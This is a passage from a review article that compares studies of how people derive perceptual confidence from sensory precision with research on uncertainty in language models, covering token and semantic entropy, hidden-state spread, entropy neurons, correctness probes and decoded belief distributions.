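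$$d = \frac{2 \cdot 4 \cdot x}{\sigma^2 + 5^2}$$

The probability that a line measured at 8° belongs to the 4° category is 0.93 with no noise, 0.78 with 5° of noise and 0.63 with 10°.

The other task resembled the monkey experiment of Walker and colleagues, with a narrow category (a standard deviation of 3°) and a wide one (12°) around the same centre. As in that experiment, people had to take their uncertainty into account even to choose well.

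Adler and Ma scored each model by summing the log probabilities it assigned to each response after being fitted to the others. A Bayesian model scored 2,265 points higher (95% interval 498 to 4,253) than one that used only the measured angle and ignored noise, so people did use their uncertainty. But a simple heuristic beat an improved Bayesian model by 1,398 points (571 to 2,644) and fitted noticeably better for the clearest images. In this heuristic, the boundaries between ratings shift linearly as noise increases, and the observer never calculates a probability.

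The difference is statistically large, but it comes from 47,520 trials. On a typical trial, the heuristic gave the person's actual response a probability only about 3% higher than the Bayesian model did, such as 0.309 instead of 0.300. Behaviour this close to the Bayesian model could fairly be called "approximately Bayesian", and Adler and Ma accept that the choice between that label and "non-Bayesian" is partly semantic.

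The Bayesian account could still be right if people calculate correctly from mistaken beliefs. When Adler and Ma allowed the Bayesian observer's assumed noise to differ from its actual noise, it still trailed the best heuristic, but by only 362 points (162 to 602). They also tested a model in which precision contributes directly to confidence, as part of a weighted average with the probability of being correct. This model did better than one that ignores noise, but was 3,478 points behind the linear heuristic.

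People might also fail to be Bayesian just because such tasks are complicated. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, therefore used one of the simplest possible tasks. People judged whether a grating, shown at one of three levels of contrast, tilted 45° to the left or right. The alternative to the Bayesian hypothesis was that people set their confidence criteria directly on the strength of the sensory evidence, without converting it to a probability.

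Let $x$ be the strength of the evidence in units of its noise, and let $d'$ be the distance between the average evidence for a left tilt and for a right tilt, in the same units. The log odds that the choice is correct are $d' \times x$. Evidence of strength 1 gives odds of 1.6 to 1 in a hard condition with $d'$ = 0.5, and 7.4 to 1 in an easy condition with $d'$ = 2. To report high confidence at odds of 2.7 to 1, an observer would need evidence of strength 2 in the hard condition but only 0.5 in the easy one. A Bayesian observer who knows the difficulty should therefore greatly change the criterion, the strength of evidence needed to report high confidence, while an observer who relies on raw evidence should keep it the same.

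Xue and colleagues ran this test on three experiments with 20 people each, which gave participants progressively more help in judging the difficulty. They measured the change in the criteria between the hard and easy conditions as the difference divided by the sum, so zero means no change. A move from 2 to 0.5 would score 0.6.

| Information about difficulty | Change in evidence criteria | Change in log-odds criteria | Average AIC advantage of raw-evidence models |
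|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the visible contrast | 0.09 | 0.44 | 2,122 |
| A cue on every trial | 0.17 | 0.46 | 591 |
| Same difficulty for 120 trials, with feedback | 0.19 | 0.51 | 361 |

The Bayesian hypothesis predicts zeros in the log-odds column, but the evidence criteria were much more stable than the log-odds criteria in every experiment. The researchers also fitted eight pairs of models. Each pair had a Bayesian and a raw-evidence version with the same assumptions about lapses and other details, and the raw-evidence version did better in every comparison. Per trial, its advantage was about the same in the first two experiments and a third smaller in the last. Its total advantage was much larger in the first experiment mainly because that experiment had almost four times as many trials.

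Practice made people more Bayesian. From the first half of the last experiment to the second, the change score rose from 0.24 to 0.47 for the evidence criteria and fell from 0.77 to 0.52 for the log-odds criteria. Xue and colleagues still see the later pattern as closer to raw evidence, but the two scores are so similar that the pattern fits neither hypothesis well. Each person completed only 720 trials, so the shift might have continued with more practice.

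A defender of the Bayesian account could say that people misjudged how much the conditions differed. Xue and colleagues think this unlikely given the cues and feedback, and they object that a Bayesian model can fit anything if the modeller is free to choose the observer's beliefs. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence and its deviations from accuracy*, however, uses such a model to explain how monkeys bet on their judgements of moving dots. Xue and colleagues reject only the specific hypothesis, and they allow that fixed criteria could be the best an observer with limited flexibility can do.

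Adler and Ma rejected a model with fixed criteria, while Xue and colleagues found that criteria are nearly fixed, but these results are compatible because the criteria are in different units. In the model Adler and Ma rejected, the criteria were fixed in degrees, so they didn't change with noise. Xue and colleagues measured evidence in multiples of its noise, as in the ratio that Boundy-Singer and colleagues use. An observer who judges distance relative to noise, without working out the probability of being correct, could produce much of both results.

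Such an observer might not have to estimate precision. If lowering a grating's contrast weakens the signal from visual neurons but leaves their noise about the same, the signal will cross a fixed threshold less often, and confidence would fall. This explanation works less well for Adler and Ma's task with two categories centred on the same angle, where people's choices also took account of noise.

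### Reports that leave precision behind

People may also judge their confidence from only part of the evidence. Suppose the evidence in someone's visual system is 10 units for a face and 2 for a house on one trial, and 14 for a face and 12 for a house on another. "Face" is the better answer both times, and it is much more likely to be right on the first trial. If they considered only the evidence for a face, however, they would be more confident on the second.

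Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, looked for this error in six people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients judged whether a degraded image showed a face or a house and reported high or low confidence with the same button press. A decoder trained on which kind of image was shown used brain activity to estimate the evidence for each answer on every trial. The balance of evidence between the two answers predicted the patients' choices better than the evidence for the chosen answer alone, but it did not predict their confidence any better. When the two were compared directly, the evidence for the chosen answer alone had a 73% probability of being the better predictor of confidence, where 50% would be chance.

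That is modest support from a small group. Adler and Ma also point out that the rule can't be general. In their task, people judged whether a line came from a narrow or a wide category. Lines from the wide category were most common near the centre, so the evidence for "wide", taken alone, gets weaker as a line tilts further away. But people who answered "wide" became more confident as the tilt increased, as they should if they also considered how unlikely the narrow category had become.

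Reported confidence can also change after perception is over. In *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* (Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues, 2020), 28 people judged the direction of moving dots and then learned which of four partners they were working with. They next reported their confidence, and the answer reported with higher confidence became the pair's answer. The partners, which were actually simulated, were all as accurate as the participant but differed in average confidence. The best strategy was to match the partner's average confidence, because someone who always reported less confidence than their partner would never overrule the partner's mistakes.

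People reported more confidence when the motion was clearer and when their partner was more confident. The partner can't have affected how precisely people saw the dots, because they had already judged the motion. While the partner's identity was on the screen, activity in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, varied with the clarity of the motion but not with the partner. Activity in the lateral frontal pole varied with both, and was higher with very cautious or very confident partners, who required the most adjustment. Bang and colleagues conclude that the lateral frontal pole helps convert a private sense of confidence into a public report.

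Incentives can shift confidence even without a partner. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line and how confident they were. On other trials, people adjusted a new line to match the one they had just seen, which gave a separate measure of how long it looked. People learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared.

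The researchers biased people's answers in three ways, each with a different group. The first group saw lines with arrowheads on the ends, which make a line look longer or shorter (the Müller-Lyer illusion). For the second group, one answer was correct three times as often as the other. The third group lost five points for one kind of error and one point for the other. All three manipulations shifted confidence across 204 people, although the researchers had previously found that only the illusion changes how long a line looks.

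It is reasonable to be more confident in the more common answer, because it is more likely to be right. But penalties carry no information about the length of the line. If penalties shift confidence, a change in someone's ratings doesn't by itself show that what they saw changed, let alone how precisely they saw it.

### Changing the brain to find causes

A brain area whose activity correlates with confidence may contribute to any of these steps, or to none. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) divided the cortex into 200 regions and tried to predict confidence from the average activity in each, using data from 50 people who had each completed about 700 trials. When they combined results across people, they could decode confidence from only 3.5% of regions. But 72.5% of regions predicted confidence in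 at least one person, even after correction for the number of tests. Many regions also had opposite relations to behaviour in different people.

It is unlikely that three-quarters of the cortex computes confidence. A region could instead supply the evidence, receive the result, prepare the response or respond to alertness. Researchers could also decode reaction time from 90% of regions, so some decoders of confidence may have been detecting hesitation. To learn what a region contributes, researchers have to change its activity and measure the effect on confidence.

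#### Stimulating visual areas

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, passed small currents into the middle temporal area (MT) and the neighbouring area MST, where neurons respond to motion in particular directions. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a small guaranteed reward instead of answering. Stimulation acted like stronger motion in the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. The monkeys chose that direction more often. They took the guaranteed reward less often when the dots were moving in that direction, and more often when they were not. Across 63 sites, the shift in choices and the shift in confidence had a correlation of 0.87.

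Activity in these areas therefore helps cause both the choice and the confidence in it. But the stimulation mainly changed the evidence's distance from the boundary rather than the noise, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that precision affects confidence. The monkeys also took the sure reward about as often with stimulation as without it, so they didn't treat the artificial signal as suspect.

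A current ten times stronger activated neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkeys became less accurate and also less confident, taking the sure reward on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

Another experiment did the reverse and silenced small groups of MT neurons with light. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that this also changed choices and confidence, but the effects faded during each session. Later stages of processing apparently adjusted to the loss, so an area may normally play a part even if silencing it has no lasting effect.

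Accuracy and confidence can also move in opposite directions. In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy but increases decision confidence*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012) used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head induces brief currents in the brain. Six people judged whether a small bar tilted left or right. The pulse came a tenth of a second after the bar appeared and was too weak to make them see a flash. When the researchers stimulated visual cortex instead of a control site at the top of the head, accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points, but confidence rose in five people and did not change in the sixth.

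The best of five models explained this by a 12% increase in noise, with no change in the average signal or in the criteria for high confidence. A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose that the evidence averages 0.75 in favour of the correct answer, that its noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that a person reports high confidence when the evidence exceeds 1 in either direction:

| Noise | Correct answers | High-confidence reports |
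|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 77.3% | 44.1% |
| 1.12 | 74.8% | 47.1% |

Greater noise causes more errors by pushing the evidence across the decision boundary more often, but it also pushes the evidence past the confidence criteria more often. A weaker signal would lower both accuracy and confidence. The strong current in MT may have done this by blurring the difference between the signals for the two directions.

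If this explanation is right, people's estimates of their own noise did not increase as much as the noise did. Precision fell and confidence rose, whereas an observer who monitored precision from moment to moment would have reported lower confidence. Rahnev and colleagues limit the explanation to changes too small to notice, because people might deliberately lower their confidence after an obvious disturbance. In other experiments, stronger stimulation has reduced both accuracy and the visibility of the stimulus.

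The increase in noise is also inferred from behaviour. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence in a perceptual decision* makes this criticism of both the TMS and the microstimulation experiments. That study made the motion of the dots more erratic without changing its average strength, and used recordings from MT and MST to confirm that the neural evidence changed in the same way.

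*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reports a similar effect in an artificial neural network. Adding random noise to the network's first layer lowered its accuracy but raised its confidence. Adding noise to the second-to-last layer mainly made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which resembles the effect of TMS on human prefrontal cortex. The stage at which noise enters therefore seems to matter in these simulations, although the paper notes that simpler models can also explain the results.

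#### Changing confidence but not accuracy

Some interventions seem to act after the evidence has produced a choice. Peters and colleagues cite experiments in which inactivating a cortical or subcortical structure changed confidence but not accuracy. The best-known subcortical example is Komura and colleagues' (2013) study of the monkey pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with extensive connections to visual cortex. If accuracy doesn't change, the intervention probably left the sensory evidence intact and affected something else that confidence requires, perhaps the estimate of noise, the comparison with a criterion or the animal's willingness to take a risk.

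*Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* found a similar dissociation in people. TMS over the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, disrupted confidence in a visual judgement without affecting its accuracy. This suggests that confidence draws partly on information from the act of responding, which a decoder of visual precision would miss.

Disrupting an area may only make confidence noisier. Moving confidence up or down on demand is harder. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) attempted this with brain scans in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*. They first trained a decoder to distinguish high from low confidence using activity in frontal and parietal cortex. Ten people in the scanner then tried to make a disc on a screen grow, using any mental strategy they liked, and earned more money for a larger disc.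 The disc's size depended on how closely their brain activity matched the decoder's pattern for high confidence or, in separate sessions a week apart, for low confidence. Participants could not tell which pattern the researchers were rewarding.

Ten people judged moving dots before and after training for high confidence and training for low confidence. Confidence rose in nine of them after the high-confidence training and fell in seven after the low-confidence training. In the first week, the high-confidence training raised confidence by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale, and the low-confidence training lowered it by less. Accuracy did not change after either training. The evidence for the increase in confidence is stronger than the evidence for the decrease, which was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.047), and only after a correction for weaker effects in the second week.

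Confidence can change without a matching change in the quality of the perceptual decision. Cortese and colleagues argue that participants in their neurofeedback experiment did not just shift their criteria for reporting confidence, and that the brain computes confidence at a later stage than the choice. But their decoder was trained on confidence reports, so the brain activity that participants were rewarded for producing may not represent precision.

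## What could count as precision inside a language model

Precision had a clear meaning in the brain experiments because people judged a single number, the angle of a grating. The experimenter knew the true angle, and the same grating produced different brain activity each time it appeared. An ordinary question to a language model has none of these features. The possible answers usually have no order, and the same text produces the same hidden states every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The answers vary only because the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

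This limits what a stimulus-trained decoder could find. With no noise in the hidden states, an experimenter could in principle work out almost exactly which text was the input. The decoded posterior over texts would be extremely narrow even for a question the model answers by guessing. If a language model has anything like precision, it has to be the spread of a distribution over answers that the hidden state represents or produces.

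In exchange, researchers get far better access:

| | Person in a scanner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | One angle, with a known true value | Usually an answer in words |
| Same input again | Different activity each time | Same hidden states, but different sampled text |
| Measurement | Noisy averages over thousands of neurons | Exact values of every internal number |
| Intervention | Coarse stimulation from outside | Researchers can set any number and rerun the model |

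A noisy scanner therefore can't explain weak correlations in a model, but it is still hard to decide which of the many available numbers to treat as uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing measures by the stage at which they are taken: the updates that each component adds, the hidden state, the token probabilities, or the meanings of the answers. Each stage determines the next and discards some information, so the hidden state can contain a signal that the answers lack, but not the reverse. Most of the experiments on models' internals used models with public weights and at most 14 billion parameters.

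### Token probabilities

The last step of the model turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token. The software converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Users can change the temperature $T$, and higher values flatten the distribution. Token entropy is the entropy of this distribution, so four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. For longer answers, researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens.

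Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next piece of text, which is not the same as uncertainty about the answer. A model that is equally likely to begin "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris" has 1.6 bits of entropy at the first token, even though all three give the same answer. Conversely, *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out that the meaning of an answer can be uncertain even when every token is nearly certain. After the software picks the first few letters of one name, the rest follows with high probability, even if another name was almost as likely at the start.

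Token entropy is a weak guide to whether generated code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that programs that failed their tests had only marginally higher average entropy than programs that passed, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

Token probabilities can also rank answers usefully when their absolute values are misleading. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its logit for "yes" still tended to exceed its logit for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid, and this lead separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The average lead was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold at which the answer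 would switch to "no". Moving that threshold, which required fitting only one number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. As with human confidence criteria, the same evidence can produce very different responses depending on the threshold.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, removed the effect of wording. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to check whether each pair of answers implied each other. Answers that did so went into the same cluster. In the simplest version of the method, the probability $p_c$ of a meaning is the share of answers in its cluster, and semantic entropy is

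$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If seven of the ten answers share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, semantic entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings, and zero if they all had the same meaning.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without clustering answers by meaning. Unlike a correctness probe, it does not require answers labeled right or wrong.

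Semantic entropy resembles the spread of a viewer's repeated estimates of the same line. The viewer's spread gives only an average over trials, whereas a language model's sampled answers all start from exactly the same hidden states at the end of the question. Semantic entropy therefore measures the spread of answers from one internal state, which makes it closer to a single-trial measure than the viewer's spread is.

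Semantic entropy fails most seriously when a model is consistently wrong. If all ten answers repeat the same misconception, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say the method isn't meant to detect such errors, but these errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed.

Other failures come from the estimate. A meaning that the model produces 10% of the time will be missing from a set of ten samples 35% of the time. The clustering can also separate answers that should count as the same. One model, asked when a television service was launched, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method treated this as uncertainty. Finally, the result depends on temperature. At a temperature close to zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, so semantic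 entropy falls to zero without any change in the model.

### Not knowing, and having several good answers

"Name a city in France" produces high semantic entropy because it has many correct answers. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more training would not reduce it. "When was this obscure painter born?" may produce the same entropy because the model has not learned the date. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

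The standard way to separate them is to compare several versions of a model that fit the training data about equally well:

$$\underbrace{H[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{within each version}} + \underbrace{I[y; \theta \mid x]}_{\text{disagreement between versions}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the weights of one version. If two versions each give answers A and B a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it within the individual versions. The total is also 1 bit if one version always answers A and the other always answers B, but all of it then comes from disagreement between them. Sampling from only one of these two versions would give an entropy of zero.

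Training many versions of a large model is impractical, so researchers use substitutes, such as comparing different models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) sampled three programs from each of two models and grouped them by how they behaved on tests. All six programs behaved alike on only 6% of problems, much less often than when the samples came from one model. Some confident errors therefore showed up as disagreement. But disagreement between models from different developers does not measure either model's internal state.

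Another substitute needs only one model. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a measure from Yadkori and colleagues in which researchers ask a question repeatedly, include earlier answers in the prompt, and measure how strongly the answers depend on one another. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first. If both are good answers, having A in the prompt may not affect the next answer, in which case the dependence is zero. If the model is guessing and copies whichever answer is in the prompt, the dependence is 1 bit.

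Researchers don't agree on which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Semantic Energy* classifies it as aleatoric because it captures only the randomness in one model's output. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect answers that are arbitrary and wrong, which suggests a lack of knowledge. The label depends partly on the question, because when only one answer can be right, a wide spread of meanings usually means that the model lacks the information.

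### The spread of hidden states

Researchers can also measure spread before the answers become text. INSIDE, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples $K$ answers, takes one hidden state from each, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the $K \times K$ matrix of covariances between the hidden states and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The score is high when the hidden states point in many different directions and very low when they are nearly identical.

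The spread of the hidden states looks like the inverse of precision, but the states differ only because the sampled texts differ. The method is therefore another measure of how much the answers vary, taken from the hidden states instead of the text, and it has the same difficulty with errors that the model repeats across samples. When Liang and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it performed at chance because single-letter answers produced almost identical hidden states.

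A researcher could instead supply the missing noise by adding random numbers to a hidden state and checking whether the answer changes. A simple case shows what this would measure. Suppose that the leading answer is ahead of its rival by $m$ logits, and the researcher adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to each number in the final hidden state. Ignoring normalisation, the answer survives with probability

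$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s\,\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $w$ is the difference between the weights that produce the two logits. This has the same form as the earlier formula for confidence in a two-way choice, but the noise now comes from the researcher. With a lead of 2, the answer survives 98% of the time if $s\lVert w \rVert$ is 1, and 84% of the time if it is 2, although nothing about the model's knowledge has changed. At this stage, the test only measures the logit lead again, which the token probabilities already provide. Noise in an earlier layer passes through more processing and could reveal how robust the answer is, but its size would still be arbitrary. Even the ranking of questions might depend on the layer.

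### The size of activations

In the spike-count code, four times as many spikes mean four times the precision. The equivalent in a language model would be a hidden-state vector with a larger magnitude. But most models normalise the final hidden state before calculating logits. A common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying every number by four therefore leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, so overall size alone can't indicate precision in the model's answer.

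The size of the hidden state can affect confidence, depending on the direction in which it grows. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies last-layer "entropy neurons", which write large values into directions of the hidden state that have almost no direct effect on any logit. Suppose that the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has a length of 3 and gives the more likely of two tokens a lead of 3 logits, or a probability of 95%. If an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles, the total length rises from 3 to 5, so normalisation shrinks the part that affects the logits to three-fifths of the size it would otherwise have. The token's lead falls to 1.8 logits and its probability to 86%.

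Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing a neuron at its average activity while either letting the normalisation respond or holding it constant. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the normalisation constant removed much of the effect on the model's predictions. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, it made no significant difference. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the output by over 3% but changed the model's prediction error by only 0.1%.

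These neurons resemble the normalisation that may produce gain variability in visual cortex, and the causal evidence is much stronger than any from the brain. But they regulate how sharply the model predicts the next token, which need not correspond to uncertainty about a fact. In Stolfo and colleagues' detailed case study, the neurons made the model's predictions less confident on repeated text. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that this evidence came from artificial repetitions and short natural ones, so it doesn't show how the neurons behave when a model has to reconcile a document with what it learned in training.

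### Correctness probes

A correctness probe makes no assumption about which property of the hidden state matters. Researchers collect hidden states $h$ from right and wrong answers and fit a weight for each number:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) fitted such probes to 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models processed right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, and the probes separated the right answers from the wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

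The researchers then classified each answer by whether its hidden state was closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones, within a subspace of two to eight dimensions. This worked about as well as a trained probe, and methods that also used the spread of each group did no better. The hidden states for right and wrong answers therefore differ in position, and the probe uses that position rather than the spread. Measures that needed no correctness labels, including the length of the hidden state, were weak predictors, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62.

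Misconceptions show why predicting correctness differs from measuring precision. When a model holds a misconception, its representation can be precise but wrong, as in a visual illusion. A perfect measure of precision should then be high, even though a perfect correctness probe should give a low chance of being right. Cho and colleagues found that probes greatly outperformed semantic entropy on the misconception questions, where correctness and precision are most likely to diverge, but only matched it on standard ones.

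On more ordinary questions, the hidden state adds fairly little to what the outputs already show. Liang and colleagues predicted whether a Qwen2.5-7B model answered trivia questions from TriviaQA correctly. Using the meanings of its answers, they reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. On MMLU, the same additions raised it only from 0.796 to 0.807.

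#### Checking what a probe has learned

Even on new questions, a probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control, an identical probe trained on meaningless labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method on hidden states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. It shuffled the labels among states at the same point, so the control probe could succeed only by recognising the point and predicting its average success rate. Subtracting the control's AUROC from the real probe's shows how much the real probe learned beyond these averages.

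A probe can predict errors by detecting wording typical of hard questions. Testing it on shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and correctness. Researchers also need a baseline that uses only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe could predict errors there by detecting "2025" in the text. The paper therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events and compares the probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as year, topic, length and keywords. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this baseline.

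How useful hidden states appear can depend heavily on the baseline they are compared with. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), token probabilities combined with six features of the question had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683), and adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by only about 0.05. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did for a 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818). The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text.

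These baselines serve the same purpose as keeping contrast constant in a vision experiment. In language, however, each question is a different stimulus, with its own topic, length and difficulty. The closest equivalent to repeating the same grating is to compare the right and wrong answers a model gives to the same question.

Probes do much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. Their probes achieved a within-question AUROC of about 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for another, 0.07 to 0.24 lower than when answers to all questions were pooled. The probes had mostly learned which questions a model tends to get right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a higher AUROC, 0.74, but from only 73 pairs of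 answers. This comparison is still less clean than showing the same grating repeatedly, because the hidden states differ only through the words the model has already written, and those words may themselves show which answer is better.

Villuri and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which the wrong conclusion used the same words as the right one but with the roles swapped. A probe given only the conclusion reached 0.592, while one given the premises as well reached 0.915. The hidden state therefore clearly contained the result of a comparison and not just a trace of the wording. That result indicated whether the conclusion followed, but not how uncertain the model was about it.

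#### Transfer to new questions

A measure of precision should keep its meaning when the subject matter changes, an invariance that Walker and colleagues require of neural measures. Correctness probes meet this requirement only sometimes. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so some probes did worse than chance. Training on several datasets together raised the range to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

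The probes of Xi and colleagues transferred much better. After training on trivia questions alone, the probe for Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.015 on new trivia questions and between 0.014 and 0.078 on three other datasets. The probes probably transferred better because the tasks were more similar. Xi and colleagues used four sets of short factual questions, whereas Cho and colleagues also included multiple-choice questions and claims to verify. On mathematics, Xi and colleagues' probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

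Longer training can make transfer worse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a whole model to predict correctness from its final hidden state. As training continued, the error on the training questions kept falling, but the Brier score on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.184 to 0.258, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

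### Decoding a whole distribution

The nearest equivalents to decoded uncertainty come from tasks where the model does have to represent a distribution that researchers can specify. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and asked for the next one. This restores the continuous variable that ordinary questions lack. For each series they sampled 100 predictions, then trained a probe to recover seven quantiles of those predictions from the hidden states before the model had produced a single digit. The probe minimised

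$$\max\bigl(\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the probe's estimate of the quantile, $y$ is a sampled prediction and $\tau$ is the quantile's level. For $\tau = 0.9$, guessing one unit too low costs 0.9 and guessing one unit too high costs 0.1, so the best estimate has 90% of the samples below it.

The distance between the probe's 25% and 75% quantiles closely followed the real spread of the model's predictions. On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the samples. On real series such as passenger numbers, the intervals contained 68% when the probe was trained only on artificial data and 82% when it was trained on other real datasets. The hidden state therefore encodes how widely the model's predictions will spread, although the encoding varies somewhat between kinds of data. Jagged series tend to produce wide predictions, so this test also needs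 a baseline that uses only the input. The spread also doesn't measure accuracy, since the model's predictions could be close together and still be wrong.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, had an even better reference, because they could calculate the correct posterior distribution. They gave six models long strings of letters from artificial processes that switch between hidden conditions. After each letter, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of every condition:

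$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of current probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting letter $x$ while moving from one condition to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Linear probes recovered this distribution from the hidden states, accounting for 83% to 99% of its variance at the best layer across 40 processes. Probes trained on shuffled or random distributions failed almost completely. The researchers also changed the part of the hidden state that the probe had identified. The models predicted the next letter about as well as before when the new values represented the appropriate distribution, and much worse when they represented an unrelated one. This is direct evidence, of a kind that brain scans alone cannot provide, that the models use the represented distribution.

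The letter strings are far from ordinary language, and the models had processed at least 15,000 letters before the probes were fitted. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to normal use by hiding a variable with eight possible states in more natural text. The posterior could again be read from the hidden states, but it was noisier than the ideal posterior.

Such decoded distributions are the closest match to precision, but they require a variable whose possible values researchers can specify in advance. For a factual question in ordinary language, the closest substitute is semantic entropy, because it measures the spread over possible answers, regardless of which is right. A correctness probe predicts only whether an answer is right. If a model's stated confidence tracks the probe's output, it may be useful, but the match doesn't show that the stated confidence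 depends on anything like precision.

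## How a language model arrives at the confidence it states

To find out where a model's stated confidence comes from, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and check whether that confidence changes too. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this at one position and one layer at a time, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from their employer, Google DeepMind.

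### When and from what

Gemma first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then gave it each question, the answer it had given, a line break, and instructions for rating its confidence, and ended with "Confidence:". Gemma had to continue with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. Each phrase starts with a different token, so the first token after the colon identifies the rating. The ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71.

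A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so at the line break Gemma has processed the question and answer but not the request for a rating. On the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only when asked, by attending from the final colon back to the question and answer. On the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, it has already evaluated the answer by the line break and retrieves the result at the colon.

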